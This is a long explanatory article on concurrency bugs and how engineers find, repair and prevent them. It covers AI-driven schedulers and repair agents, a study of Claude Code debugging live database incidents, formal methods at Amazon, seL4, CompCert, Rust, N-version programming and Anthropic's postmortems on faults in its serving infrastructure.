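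The 91 microseconds come from failed runs, in which a thread may have paused for unusually long, so the usual window for these bugs could be much narrower. Some programs ran thousands of times before failing. The sample contains only bugs the researchers could reproduce. Kasikci and colleagues expect the method to work less well for programs whose threads interact very often, and they excluded atomicity violations involving more than one variable.

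### One seed for a whole cluster

Deterministic simulation makes a recording unnecessary. The best-known example is FoundationDB, a distributed database whose developers can simulate an entire cluster in one thread. The simulation runs the production database code with a simulated network, disks and clock. A random number generator determines when each message arrives, which machine loses power and which disk write fails.

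Such a generator isn't truly random, because it produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. One seed therefore fixes all the timing and injected faults in a run. When a test fails, the developers need only the seed and the version of the code to repeat the failure exactly. They can add print statements when they repeat it, because printing does not affect the simulated clock.

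The simulation can also skip periods when nothing happens. In a simulated version of Amazon's DNS software, for example, an Enactor could fall an hour behind the others in a fraction of a second of real time. The generator could produce thousands of such delays in a night and combine each with a clean-up at a different moment.

This works only if every source of variation goes through the simulator. If one routine reads the real clock, starts its own thread or contacts another machine directly, two runs with the same seed can differ. FoundationDB's developers planned for this from the start and wrote the database in Flow, their own extension of C++. Adding simulation to an existing service would mean finding and replacing every such call, including those in third-party libraries. Good testing can therefore depend on early design decisions. Musuvathi and colleagues end their account of CHESS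 by asking that every platform for concurrent programs be designed to allow controlled testing.

A simulator injects only the faults that its developers have thought of, and a simulated disk may behave more predictably than a real one. A single-threaded simulation also can't reproduce lock contention between 64 processor cores, so it would probably have missed Microsoft's defect. The evidence for the method is largely its developers' experience, since nobody has built the same database without simulation for comparison.

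### An AI agent that plans the schedule

All of these schedulers choose between threads without using any information about what the program is for. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, October 2026) uses an AI agent to read the code and decide which orders of events look dangerous. The system first runs the program ten times and records which shared variables each thread uses and which locks it holds. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reads the relevant code, proposes a possible bug, and writes a plan that puts a few events in order and may require a variable to have a certain value. A controlled scheduler holds threads back to follow the plan and makes all other choices at random.

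One of the bugs it found was in SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code. SpiderMonkey keeps a list of compiled code blocks and a flag that shows whether the list has anything in it. When the flag is false, the program skips a safety check on memory. The failure happens like this:

1. The main thread removes the last block under a lock, notes that none are left, and releases the lock.
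2. Before it can set the flag to false, a second thread adds a new block and sets the flag to true.
3. The main thread sets the flag to false, although the list is no longer empty.
4. The second thread tries to read memory outside its limits. The program skips the check and crashes.

This resembles the shared counter whose threads release the lock between reading and writing. The agent's first plan required only that step 3 follow step 2. Every run followed that order, but none crashed, because the second thread then added another block, which corrected the flag. The agent used this result to write a second plan, in which the second thread was already reading memory when the flag changed. This plan produced the crash.

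On 52 mostly small programs, REINS found 48 bugs, and the two best existing tools found 47 and 46. REINS never needed more than about 100 schedules to find a bug, while the other two sometimes needed thousands. But it was 100 to 1,000 times slower, with a median time of about seven minutes, because the agent's reasoning took so long.

A larger test used 75 versions of 15 programs, into which other researchers had inserted 1,500 bugs. With five hours for each version, REINS found 769 bugs and its best rival, SURW, found 731. The lead is small, and each tool was run only once because the test took so long. REINS found more bugs than any other tool on six of the 15 programs, and SURW did so on another six. Simple random scheduling found 439 bugs, while random priorities set for depth 3 found 413. Thomson and colleagues' comparison ranked these two methods in the opposite order.

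REINS did badly on bugs that required a variable to reach an unusual value through many small steps. The agent often identified the condition, but its scheduler, unlike SURW's, could not switch threads in the middle of a line of code. No tool found more than about half of the 1,500 bugs within the time limit, partly because every tool used one fixed input per program and some bugs needed a different input.

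The best evidence for REINS is that it found six previously unreported bugs in two Mozilla projects, SpiderMonkey and a library called NSPR. Mozilla's developers have confirmed and fixed the three in SpiderMonkey, which has about 1.2 million lines of code. REINS detects only crashes, hangs and failed checks, so it would miss the silent wrong answers that made some of MySQL's bugs hard to trace.

### Automated repair

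Finding a concurrency bug is not enough, because repairs often fail. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that repairs Java programs without human help. Java PathFinder, a checking tool, runs the program under different interleavings until something fails. A second program removes code that cannot be involved in the failure, such as methods whose use of shared data always happens in a fixed order. A language model receives the remaining code and writes a patch, and Java PathFinder tests the patched program. The model gets up to five attempts.

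The agent fixed 29 of the 33 bugs that were not deadlocks, compared with 22 and 21 for two older repair tools that don't use language models. In two cases, one of those tools removed a race but created a deadlock. The agent fixed only four of the ten deadlocks. Over repeated runs on all 43 bugs, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a general programming agent using the same model. Part of the gain came from removing irrelevant code, since the success rate was 62 per cent without that step.

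Li and colleagues inspected the patches that had passed the checking tool and found that 5.4 per cent were wrong. In some, the tool had failed to trigger the remaining bug, and in others the model had changed what the program did. This figure is hardly comparable with the 39 per cent of concurrency repairs in operating systems that Yin and colleagues found to be incorrect. In the study by Li and colleagues, 28 of the 33 programs with bugs other than deadlocks had fewer than 300 lines. The study also excluded programs in which the checking tool couldn't find the bug, and those probably include many of the hardest cases. But the model was a version of GPT-4 from April 2024, so a current model might well do better.

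### Eight incidents in a live database

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, November 2026) describes an agent, Claude Code, working on failures that nobody had prepared as a test. A large technology company used it on a system that sends marketing messages by WhatsApp, SMS and email. The system had about 406,000 lines of code, of which 182,000 were tests, and the tests executed 84 per cent of the lines. Even so, faults in the messaging system led to eight database incidents in ten days.

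Pinto compared the agent's session records with the history of changes to the code, and counted a false start whenever the agent or a later change withdrew an earlier diagnosis or fix. Three incidents did not depend on concurrency. The agent's first fix worked in two of them, and in the third it removed the symptom and left the cause for later. All five incidents that did depend on concurrency began with a false start:

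| Incident | First diagnosis or fix | What solved it | Information the agent could not get | Error in reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A summary step timed out waiting for a lock that it held itself | Save the status earlier | Stop the step from holding the lock | Which locks were held at that moment | None |
| The system failed to release a lock on a message campaign | Check whether the release succeeded | Keep the same database connection throughout | Which locks were held at that moment | The code contradicted the first guess |
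| Messages went out too slowly | Six wrong causes, one after another | Raise a limit from five to eight | Live measurements of the message flow | The agent had not looked at the limit, which was in the configuration files |
| One process deleted rows that another was about to update | An old problem from September | Update only rows that still exist | Which environment it was examining | It held on to the old explanation |
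| A deadlock stopped messages from going out | Undo all unsaved work and try again | Undo only the failed step | The complete deadlock report | It misunderstood what the undo command did |

In the last case, the agent's fix added a new bug because it undid all unsaved work, including changes that another part of the program had made and still needed. In the slow-message case, the agent tried shortening a waiting period, among other fixes, and then reversed that change.

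The agent could read the code and run tests on a local copy, but it had little access to the production database. A person had to run any query it wrote, and a lock might be gone by the time the result came back. To see the locks in one incident, the agent had to add a monitoring routine to the software and release a new version. Each release took about 12 minutes to pass the company's checks, and the agent usually needed a release to find out that a guess was wrong.

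Pinto concludes that missing access was a more pervasive limit than faulty reasoning. Access was missing in all five concurrency incidents and was the only limit in one, but the other four also involved reasoning errors, so the difference is narrow. In the incident with the deleted rows, the agent lacked a clear sign that it was looking at a test environment instead of production. Pinto counts this as missing access, but another researcher might count it as the agent's own mistake, which would make the totals equal. The records do support Pinto's more modest point that the agent's wrong guesses were mostly reasonable given what it had seen, and that new evidence, usually from production, corrected them.

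The study covers one system at one company over ten days. Pinto worked there, directed the agent, and classified every incident alone. The study had no control group, such as a second agent with full access or a person working with the same restrictions, so it can't show that better access would have prevented the false starts. An open-weights model from DeepSeek answered about 79 per cent of the agent's requests, and the stronger Claude Opus answered about 17 per cent. Pinto did not record which model made which guess, and a stronger model might have avoided some of the reasoning errors. The company had also built the first version of the system with an AI agent, so the system may have had more concurrency bugs than usual.

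### Benchmark programs and live systems

The repair agent fixed most of its bugs within one or two attempts, while the agent at the messaging company needed 17 code changes for four of its five concurrency incidents and solved the fifth by changing a setting. Program size explains part of the difference. A model can read a 200-line program in full, but it has to choose what to read in a system of 406,000 lines. The messaging company's agent made six wrong diagnoses without reading the limit that was slowing the messages.

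Size can't be the whole explanation, because REINS found real bugs in SpiderMonkey, which is three times as large. But REINS had test cases that reached the faulty code, and it could run them any number of times while controlling the threads. At the messaging company, the failures appeared only under production load, when outside services delayed the work, so a local copy with the same data might not reproduce them. The agent needed to know which interleaving had occurred, but the code showed only which ones were possible.

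Pinto proposes a safe, read-only way for agents to query a production database, a recorder that continuously saves lock waits and complete deadlock reports, and a copy of the system that can replay real traffic. Engineers would have to build all three before the failure occurs. Some of the missing information would have been easy to provide. In the deadlock incident, the database server had written a full report to its own log, but the agent could read only the application's log, which stored errors in a field too short for the report.

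## How systems designed for correctness have fared

Controlled schedulers and recorders help programmers deal with timing faults in existing code. Many engineers would rather prevent such faults. They have tried checking designs before writing code, proving code correct, restricting what threads can do, and running several separately written versions of a program side by side.

### How a model checker explores a design

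The computer scientist Leslie Lamport developed TLA+, a language for describing designs in simple mathematics. A TLA+ specification lists the variables that make up a system's state, the steps that can change them, and the properties that must hold. A model checker called TLC starts at the initial state and finds every state that one step could lead to, then repeats this for each new state until there are no more. If a state breaks a property, TLC prints the steps that led there.

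TLC saves work by recording the states a design can reach instead of every order of steps. Two threads of 50 steps each have about 10<sup>29</sup> interleavings, but if they share no data they have only 51 × 51, or 2,601, combinations of positions. Shared data adds states, because the data can have different values when the threads are at the same positions. Extra threads add far more, and ten such threads would have about 10<sup>17</sup> combinations. Engineers therefore check a short description of the design with two or three machines instead of thousands. Yuan and colleagues found that 98 per cent of failures needed no more than three machines, which suggests that this misses little.

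The blog post *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) applies the method to the race in DynamoDB's DNS software. Its model has one Planner and two Enactors, and checks that no Enactor ever deletes the active plan. The blogger asked ChatGPT to translate another engineer's model into TLA+, but the translation treated an Enactor's whole job as one indivisible step, so the race could not appear. It appeared after the blogger split the job into taking a plan, applying it and deleting old ones. A model checker tries every interruption that the model allows but no others, so it can miss a fault when an engineer wrongly assumes that a step is indivisible.

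### Design bugs at Amazon

By 2015 Amazon's engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes the first big success, DynamoDB. Tim Rath had designed how it copies data and survives faults. He had tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and had run long stress tests on real hardware. He had also written informal proofs, which revealed several bugs.

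Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. Running on ten machines, TLC found that DynamoDB could lose data if a certain series of failures and recoveries coincided with other work. The shortest sequence that produced the loss had 35 high-level steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed the bug.

Most of the bugs that Lu and colleagues studied depended on the order of at most four memory accesses. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 35 steps here, many of which may have been necessary but could happen in only one order. This bug may therefore not be a different kind, despite the larger number. Still, a fault like this one might never have reached a bug tracker in a recognisable form.

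Another engineer specified an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing, and TLC found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a repair, but when he added it to the specification, TLC found another sequence of steps that led to the same problem. A stronger repair passed the check. Model checking thus caught, before release, an incorrect repair of the kind that Yin and colleagues counted in operating systems.

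Newcombe and colleagues were advocates of TLA+ inside Amazon, and they don't count the specifications that found nothing or the hours spent per bug. Rath's claim that more testing would not have found the data loss is also only an opinion. But two engineers separately specified the same algorithm in quite different styles and found the same bug, so the results don't seem to depend on one gifted person. Engineers also usually got useful results within two or three weeks of starting to learn the language.

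Lamport's page *Industrial Use of TLA+* includes a rare comparison from the chip maker Intel. Engineers there checked the design of a new hardware unit before writing the code that describes its circuits, and the unit had the fewest bugs per line. In the areas they had checked, only one bug reached the finished chip, because they had accepted an unfounded claim that one piece of logic would never interact with certain others.

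### What a specification leaves out

Engineers at Amazon usually ask how they can know that the code matches the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues answer that "we do not know", but argue that a correct design is still a necessary first step, because coding mistakes are very unlikely to cancel out a design mistake.

They also describe a kind of failure that they could not model, in which a server slows down briefly, its clients time out and retry, and the retries slow it further. No step in this violates the system's logic. Their 2015 description closely fits the collapse of EC2's lease manager in 2025. Microsoft's 2026 outage was also a capacity failure, and a specification that covered only which responses a gateway may return would not have revealed it.

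*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes how the company has since worked on both problems. Many engineers struggled with TLA+, which looks more like mathematics than ordinary programming, so Amazon turned to P, a language that describes a system as machines that change state and send each other messages. The team behind S3, Amazon's storage service, used P when it changed S3 so that a read always returns the latest write, and removed several design bugs early. PObserve, a tool built in 2023, compares the logs of a running system with its P specification. To study overload, engineers simulate how traffic and queues behave over time, but Brooker and Desai consider the tools for this still early in development.

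Amazon Web Services still had more than 100 TLA+ models in its code repositories, according to slides it presented at a TLA+ conference (Amazon Web Services, 2023). But Andrew (2025) wrote on a TLA+ forum, in *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, that Amazon seemed to have largely moved to the P language.

### The component that failed in October 2025

Amazon's DynamoDB outage of October 2025 is weak evidence against formal methods, because nobody had modelled the part that failed. According to Kazuya's transcript, Craig Howard said that his team had many formal models of other parts of DynamoDB but none of the DNS software.

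A model might not have prevented the outage. The team wrote one in TLA+ afterwards and found that the original design was correct. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) concludes that a model made at design time would have missed the race, because later changes introduced it. The outsider's model contains the race because it describes the software as it ran in 2025.

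An up-to-date model might have done better. Newcombe and colleagues consider being able to check each proposed change against an existing specification a major benefit. That works only if somebody recognises that a small change to the code also changes the design. Comparing logs with a specification could also have revealed the drift, if the logs contained behaviour that the specification forbade. Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB Don't Leave Me Hanging* points out that Howard spent only twelve seconds of his hour-long talk on the bug itself, so outsiders can't judge which of these checks would have caught it.

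After the outage, the team used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to draft the model and compare it with the code that had been running that day. Some of the differences it reported had led to the race, while others were only simplifications in the model, such as a fixed list of plans where the real system keeps generating new ones. Howard thought this comparison was more valuable than the model alone because customers depend on the running code.

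### A kernel with a proof

A model checker examines a design, usually a small instance of it, while a proof can cover the code itself for every input. The best-known example of such a proof is for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, and it controls what every other program may do. seL4's developers used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to show that the C code does what the specification says and nothing else. For some processors they extended this to the machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Further proofs show that a program can't read or change another's data without permission.

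The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in its about 10,000 lines of verified code since it finished the proof in 2009. Over the same period, its developers found defects in unverified configurations, including the multicore one, and small defects in every class of unverified code that the verified configurations rely on.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists that code. It includes about 340 lines of assembly language on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as modelled, that caches are managed correctly, and that no device other than the processor overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof of confidentiality leaves out timing channels, through which one program can learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take.

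The seL4 proof, the strongest for any operating system kernel, does not cover several cores running the kernel at once, which is the important gap for timing faults. *The seL4 verification project*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, lists a framework for concurrency proofs at that scale as work still to do. The seL4 result is therefore excellent evidence that proof removes faults from sequential code, but we can infer little from it about how well proof would deal with races.

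The usual objection to such proofs is the effort they take. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues first described the proof in 2009, it covered 8,700 lines of C, ran to about 200,000 lines, and had taken about 20 person-years. That is roughly half a working day for each line of C, although some of the effort went into tools and methods that others could reuse.

### The same tests for proved and ordinary compilers

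A compiler turns program text into machine code, and a faulty one can silently put a bug into a correct program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested eleven C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

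"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently mistranslated another. The bugs included 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. At least 49 of the GCC bugs and 75 of the LLVM bugs were in the middle end, the part that rewrites programs to make them faster.

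One of the eleven was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. Csmith found six bugs in its front end that produced wrong code, but the proof did not cover the front end. Two other bugs arose even though the proof was sound, because its description of the target processor omitted the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, a later tool in the chain, rejected the resulting faulty output. Csmith found no wrong code from the middle end in six years of processor time.

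The Csmith results are better evidence than most, because the researchers gave every compiler the same kind of test and had no stake in CompCert. The comparison is still imperfect because CompCert attempted fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, which left fewer places for mistakes, and because Csmith can't generate every kind of program.

Ordinary testing and repair also made a large difference. Across the versions Yang and colleagues tested, GCC and LLVM both became at least a thousand times less likely to crash on a random program. In 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million tests on LLVM overnight and found no crashes or mistranslations, so LLVM no longer had bugs that Csmith could easily find. CompCert's middle end had passed Csmith's tests eight years earlier, before its users had encountered such bugs.

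### Bugs at the edges of the proofs

CompCert and the verified seL4 kernel are sequential programs. Evidence closer to the problem of concurrency comes from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each copies data between several machines, so the proofs had to deal with messages that arrive late or out of order. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate.

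They found 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for example, assumed that one call to the operating system would deliver a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a kind of message that the network may lose or duplicate.

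Three more bugs were in the verification tools. In IronFleet, the program that ran the proof checker stopped reading the checker's output too early, so if the underlying prover crashed, the developer saw a report that the code had passed, whether or not it was correct. Another of the three bugs was an incompatible library that made the prover crash, so the two together could cause any program to pass.

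The last two were wrong specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't require a server to carry out each request exactly once. The code did remove duplicates, but when the researchers disabled this by changing seven lines, the proof still succeeded. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider exactly-once execution part of the property they set out to prove. Either way, the proof did not guarantee that a customer's payment would go through only once.

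Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in wide use. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each of these mature systems had at least one such bug. This suggests that the proofs do prevent some bugs, but that a proof of the protocol alone would prevent only about 2 per cent of the total. Storage accounted for 230 bugs, management tools for 160, and threads within one machine for only 24.

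Protocols with a published specification have the same difficulty. Raft, for example, is a protocol for keeping copies of data in agreement. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, published by Antithesis, a company that sells testing tools, describes bugs in several programs based on Raft. The protocol has a TLA+ specification, but it covers only the core, so programmers have to fill in the rest.

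### Who reads the proof?

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of proving programs correct in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof gradually, as colleagues read it, simplify it, apply it to other problems and often find mistakes. Nobody would do that for a program's proof, they said, because it is long, dull and useful for only one program. They also doubted that anyone could write an accurate specification of a real system, because the specification would be as complicated as the program and change as often.

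Work since then has answered the first objection better than the second. Nobody needs to read seL4's 200,000 lines of proof, because a small and heavily used program checks them. IronFleet's faulty tool shows that trust in such checking can be misplaced, but that bug was in the program around the checker and took a small patch to fix. The objection about specifications has held up well, as CompCert's processor description and IronFleet's missing requirement show. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), a post on Lipton's own blog, presents some of the other side by reproducing Yang and colleagues' praise of CompCert.

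In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), Hoare recalled that researchers like him had once expected large programs to become too unreliable to use unless they were proved correct. This had not happened. He credited well-managed design reviews, carefully chosen tests, years of removing errors from products in use, and defensive programming, in which code checks for conditions that should never arise. He thought that formal methods had played only a small direct part but had shaped how good engineers think. His explanation fits LLVM's improvement under Csmith testing. It fits less well where a single failure is intolerable, because users encounter errors in products before developers remove them.

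### Proofs written by AI

Proving code correct takes half a day per line, which is too much work for most software, but AI may change that. A language model can try many proofs and a proof checker rejects the wrong ones, so the model's mistakes matter less.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications of mostly short programs and asked for code with a proof that it met the specification. The models succeeded in 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language in which an automatic prover fills in much of the proof. They succeeded in 44 per cent in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

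Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures understate what they could do by late 2026. A success rate on short programs also doesn't give a cost per line for a kernel. A proof about a large concurrent system depends on finding a statement that stays true after every step of every thread, and the benchmark tasks rarely require one.

If proofs became easy to produce, the specification would be the main weakness. Someone would still have to decide, for example, that a payment must go through exactly once. AI can help with specifications too, as it did when Howard's team was looking for properties to check, but a plausible draft can exclude the problem by assumption, as ChatGPT's one-step Enactor did. Brooker and Desai expect language models to make formal methods easier to adopt by helping developers write models and specifications.

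### Deterministic by default

Ptolemy's deadlock led Lee to propose starting with parts that always give the same result and letting timing matter only where the programmer asks for it, instead of using threads, which allow every interleaving, and then ruling out the bad ones with locks.

In a process network, which Gilles Kahn described in the 1970s, each process has its own memory and communicates only by sending values through queues. A process that wants a value from a queue must wait until one arrives. It can't check whether the queue is empty and do something else instead, so the speed of other processes can't affect what it computes. The same inputs therefore produce the same sequence of values in every queue, whatever order the scheduler runs the processes in.

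In the earlier example, two threads changed a value and the listeners could receive the changes in the wrong order. In Lee's version, two producers send their values to a block called a merge, which passes them on one at a time to both the object and its listener. Timing matters only at the merge, which may put 5 before 7 or 7 before 5, but the object and the listener receive the values in the same order. The program has no locks, so programmers don't have to work out which thread holds which lock.

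Lee relies mostly on the clarity of such examples as evidence. He mentions that engineers have built safety-critical aircraft software with Lustre, a language based on a related idea, but he gives no failure rates. He also accepts that some systems, such as servers and databases, are nondeterministic by nature. If all of DynamoDB's plans had gone through one merge to a single Enactor, the race could not have happened, but the service would have lost the protection of having three Enactors. Queues also need limits in practice, and a process that falls behind can build up a backlog like the one in EC2.

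Lee thought such languages had failed to spread because programmers did not want to give up the ones they knew. He suggested keeping the familiar languages for ordinary code and using a second language only to connect the parts. MapReduce, Google's system for processing large data sets, worked somewhat like this. Programmers supplied two pieces of ordinary code, and the system handled the concurrency.

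### What Rust's compiler can rule out

Rust, a programming language now common in browsers, cloud services and operating systems, takes a narrower approach that is much more widely used. Every piece of data has one owner. Other code may borrow the data, but at any time the compiler allows either any number of readers or a single writer. A data race would break this rule, so code that could cause one doesn't compile. A lock in Rust also contains the data it protects, so a thread can't reach the counter in the earlier example without taking the lock first.

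Other kinds of race conditions are still possible. If each thread releases the lock between reading the counter and writing it back, the program compiles but can still lose updates. The compiler also accepts code in which two threads take two locks in opposite orders, which can deadlock. The code behind Amazon's race would have compiled too, since the Enactors shared no memory, only records in a DNS service.

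The best-known figures from the field come from Google. In *Rust in Android* (November 2025), Jeff Vander Stoep reported one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, which Google fixed before release. Google's C and C++ code had historically had about 1,000 per million lines. Its engineers also rolled back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes.

Memory-safety vulnerabilities include many errors unrelated to threads, such as reading past the end of a list, so the figures don't measure how many data races Rust prevented. The Rust code was also newer, so attackers and researchers had less time to examine it, but a difference of several thousandfold is hard to explain by age alone.

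Rust also lets programmers mark a block of code as unsafe, which allows operations the compiler can't check. In December 2025 the Linux kernel's maintainers recorded the first vulnerability in the kernel's Rust code, a data race. One thread moved the items of a shared list to a private list under a lock, released the lock, and went through the private list. Another thread could remove an item at the same time, in an unsafe block whose comment explained why this was harmless but didn't account for the private list. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, noted that the kernel's C code had received 159 vulnerability records on the same day, though C makes up nearly all of the kernel.

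### Several versions of one program

Designers who use redundancy expect each program to have faults but rely on the other programs not to share them. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions fail independently. Students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

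Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct answers in more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But on some inputs as many as eight programs failed together. If failures had been independent, and every program had failed in 1 per cent of the tests, the chance of eight failing together on any of the million tests would still have been only about 1 in 5,000. Knight and Leveson, quoted by Ganssle, reject independence at the 99 per cent confidence level for this problem. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

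Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson wrote a reply accusing some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment was limited, since the programmers were students working on one small problem. The researchers also counted a failure if any of 241 results was wrong, although only one, the launch decision, was a true output. They concluded that engineers must allow for shared failures when calculating the benefit of extra versions, not that extra versions are useless.

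Yang and colleagues, by contrast, never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result for a Csmith program. They attribute this to most compiler bugs occurring while the compiler works on its own internal form of the program, since these forms differ widely. Knight and Leveson's students all had to solve the same geometry problems. Versions seem more likely to fail separately if they have different internal designs as well as different programmers.

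Engineers can also use a second version of a program to detect errors instead of outvoting them. In the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and if they disagreed for long enough, the system disconnected and left the crew with backup procedures. Swedish railways set the signals to red when their two programs disagreed. As with the Therac-20's interlocks, this protection works without anyone knowing which fault has occurred, but it needs a safe state to fall back on and fails if both programs make the same mistake.

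N-version programming stayed rare because writing three versions takes about three times the work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. Versions written by one model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students, because the same training produced all of the model's versions.

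### Careful teams do everything

A company that proves its code correct usually takes other precautions too, which makes it hard to tell what the proof contributed. Rath had tested DynamoDB thoroughly before he wrote a specification. The seL4 developers run hundreds of tests for every change to the code. Amazon's engineers now combine models and proofs with random test inputs, deterministic simulation and deliberate faults, including 733 fault experiments on the retail site before one sale in 2024. For Cedar, a language for access rules, they proved properties of one implementation and then used it to test the one that customers run.

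In a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Derek Jones (2017) objected to Fonseca and colleagues' study of verified distributed systems. He argued that a fair comparison would give each technique the same resources and see which produced the most reliable software. Fonseca and colleagues had themselves warned against comparing bug counts, because the unverified systems had far more features and users.

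Comparing the proved and unproved parts of one system partly controls for differences between developers. The same people wrote CompCert's front end and middle end, and the same project maintains seL4's verified and unverified configurations, so differences in skill or patience can't explain much of the gap in bugs. Differences in difficulty still might, because proofs tend to omit whatever is hardest to describe mathematically, such as hardware, networks and several cores running at once, and those parts would probably have had more bugs anyway.

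A proper comparison of proof and testing would require an experiment like Knight and Leveson's, in which 27 people wrote the same small program. The new study could randomly assign half the participants to proof and half to testing, with equal time. This would be affordable for a program of a few hundred lines, but nobody has been willing to pay for it with a kernel like seL4, where each proof would take 20 person-years.

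## Faults in the software that runs AI models and agents

A large language model is a huge set of numbers, and conventional software uses them to produce answers. Servers collect users' requests, spread the calculations over many chips and select each word of the answer. If the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools, a program called a harness runs the commands it outputs and returns the results. This software handles many requests or processes at once, so it can have any of the faults found in other concurrent programs. These faults can be harder to notice here, because the model's answers normally vary and many requests have no single right answer to compare them with.

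### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three faults caused Claude, Anthropic's language model, to give some users worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains each fault.

The first was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some ordinary requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing sent more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent.

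On 25 August, a configuration mistake on servers that used Google's TPU chips caused a different problem. The servers sometimes assigned a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The remaining fault was in a compiler, and an earlier workaround had hidden it:

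1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token. They added a workaround.
2. In August 2025 they found the cause. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the steps could disagree about which token was the most probable. They rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.
3. The workaround had also been masking a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results.

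The compiler bug was a latent defect that behaved like a Heisenbug, changing with the operations that ran before or after it and with whether debugging tools were on. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests a race between threads. The engineers had correctly diagnosed the precision problem, but their fix exposed users to a second fault.

Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, spot checks and a release to a small group first. They missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the scores were too noisy. Suppose a model normally answers 80 per cent of 1,000 test questions correctly. Chance alone typically moves its score by about 13 questions. If 0.8 per cent of the questions go to the wrong servers, where the model is right only 60 per cent of the time, its score falls by only one or two questions on average. Tests that don't run on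 the production servers would not detect a routing error, and Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on those servers.

Users' reports contradicted each other because the faults affected different models and platforms at different rates. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to get the same server again. If 1,000 users send 50 requests each and 0.8 per cent go to the wrong server, 400 requests are affected. If these were spread at random, about a third of the users would get at least one bad answer, and hardly anyone would get more than two. With perfectly sticky routing, eight users would get only bad answers and the other 992 would see no problem.

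The engineers began investigating in late August after users complained, and the users' specific examples helped them separate the three faults. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. The engineers eventually reproduced the compiler bug with a short program that gave wrong results on a TPU and correct ones on an ordinary processor. They then replaced the faulty method of finding the most probable tokens with an exact one, which was slightly slower. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

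### A fault that needed an idle hour

In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the problems came from three changes to the harness of Claude Code, its programming agent. In one, the company deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning, which users disliked. In another, it told the model to keep its answers short, which reduced the score on one evaluation by 3 per cent.

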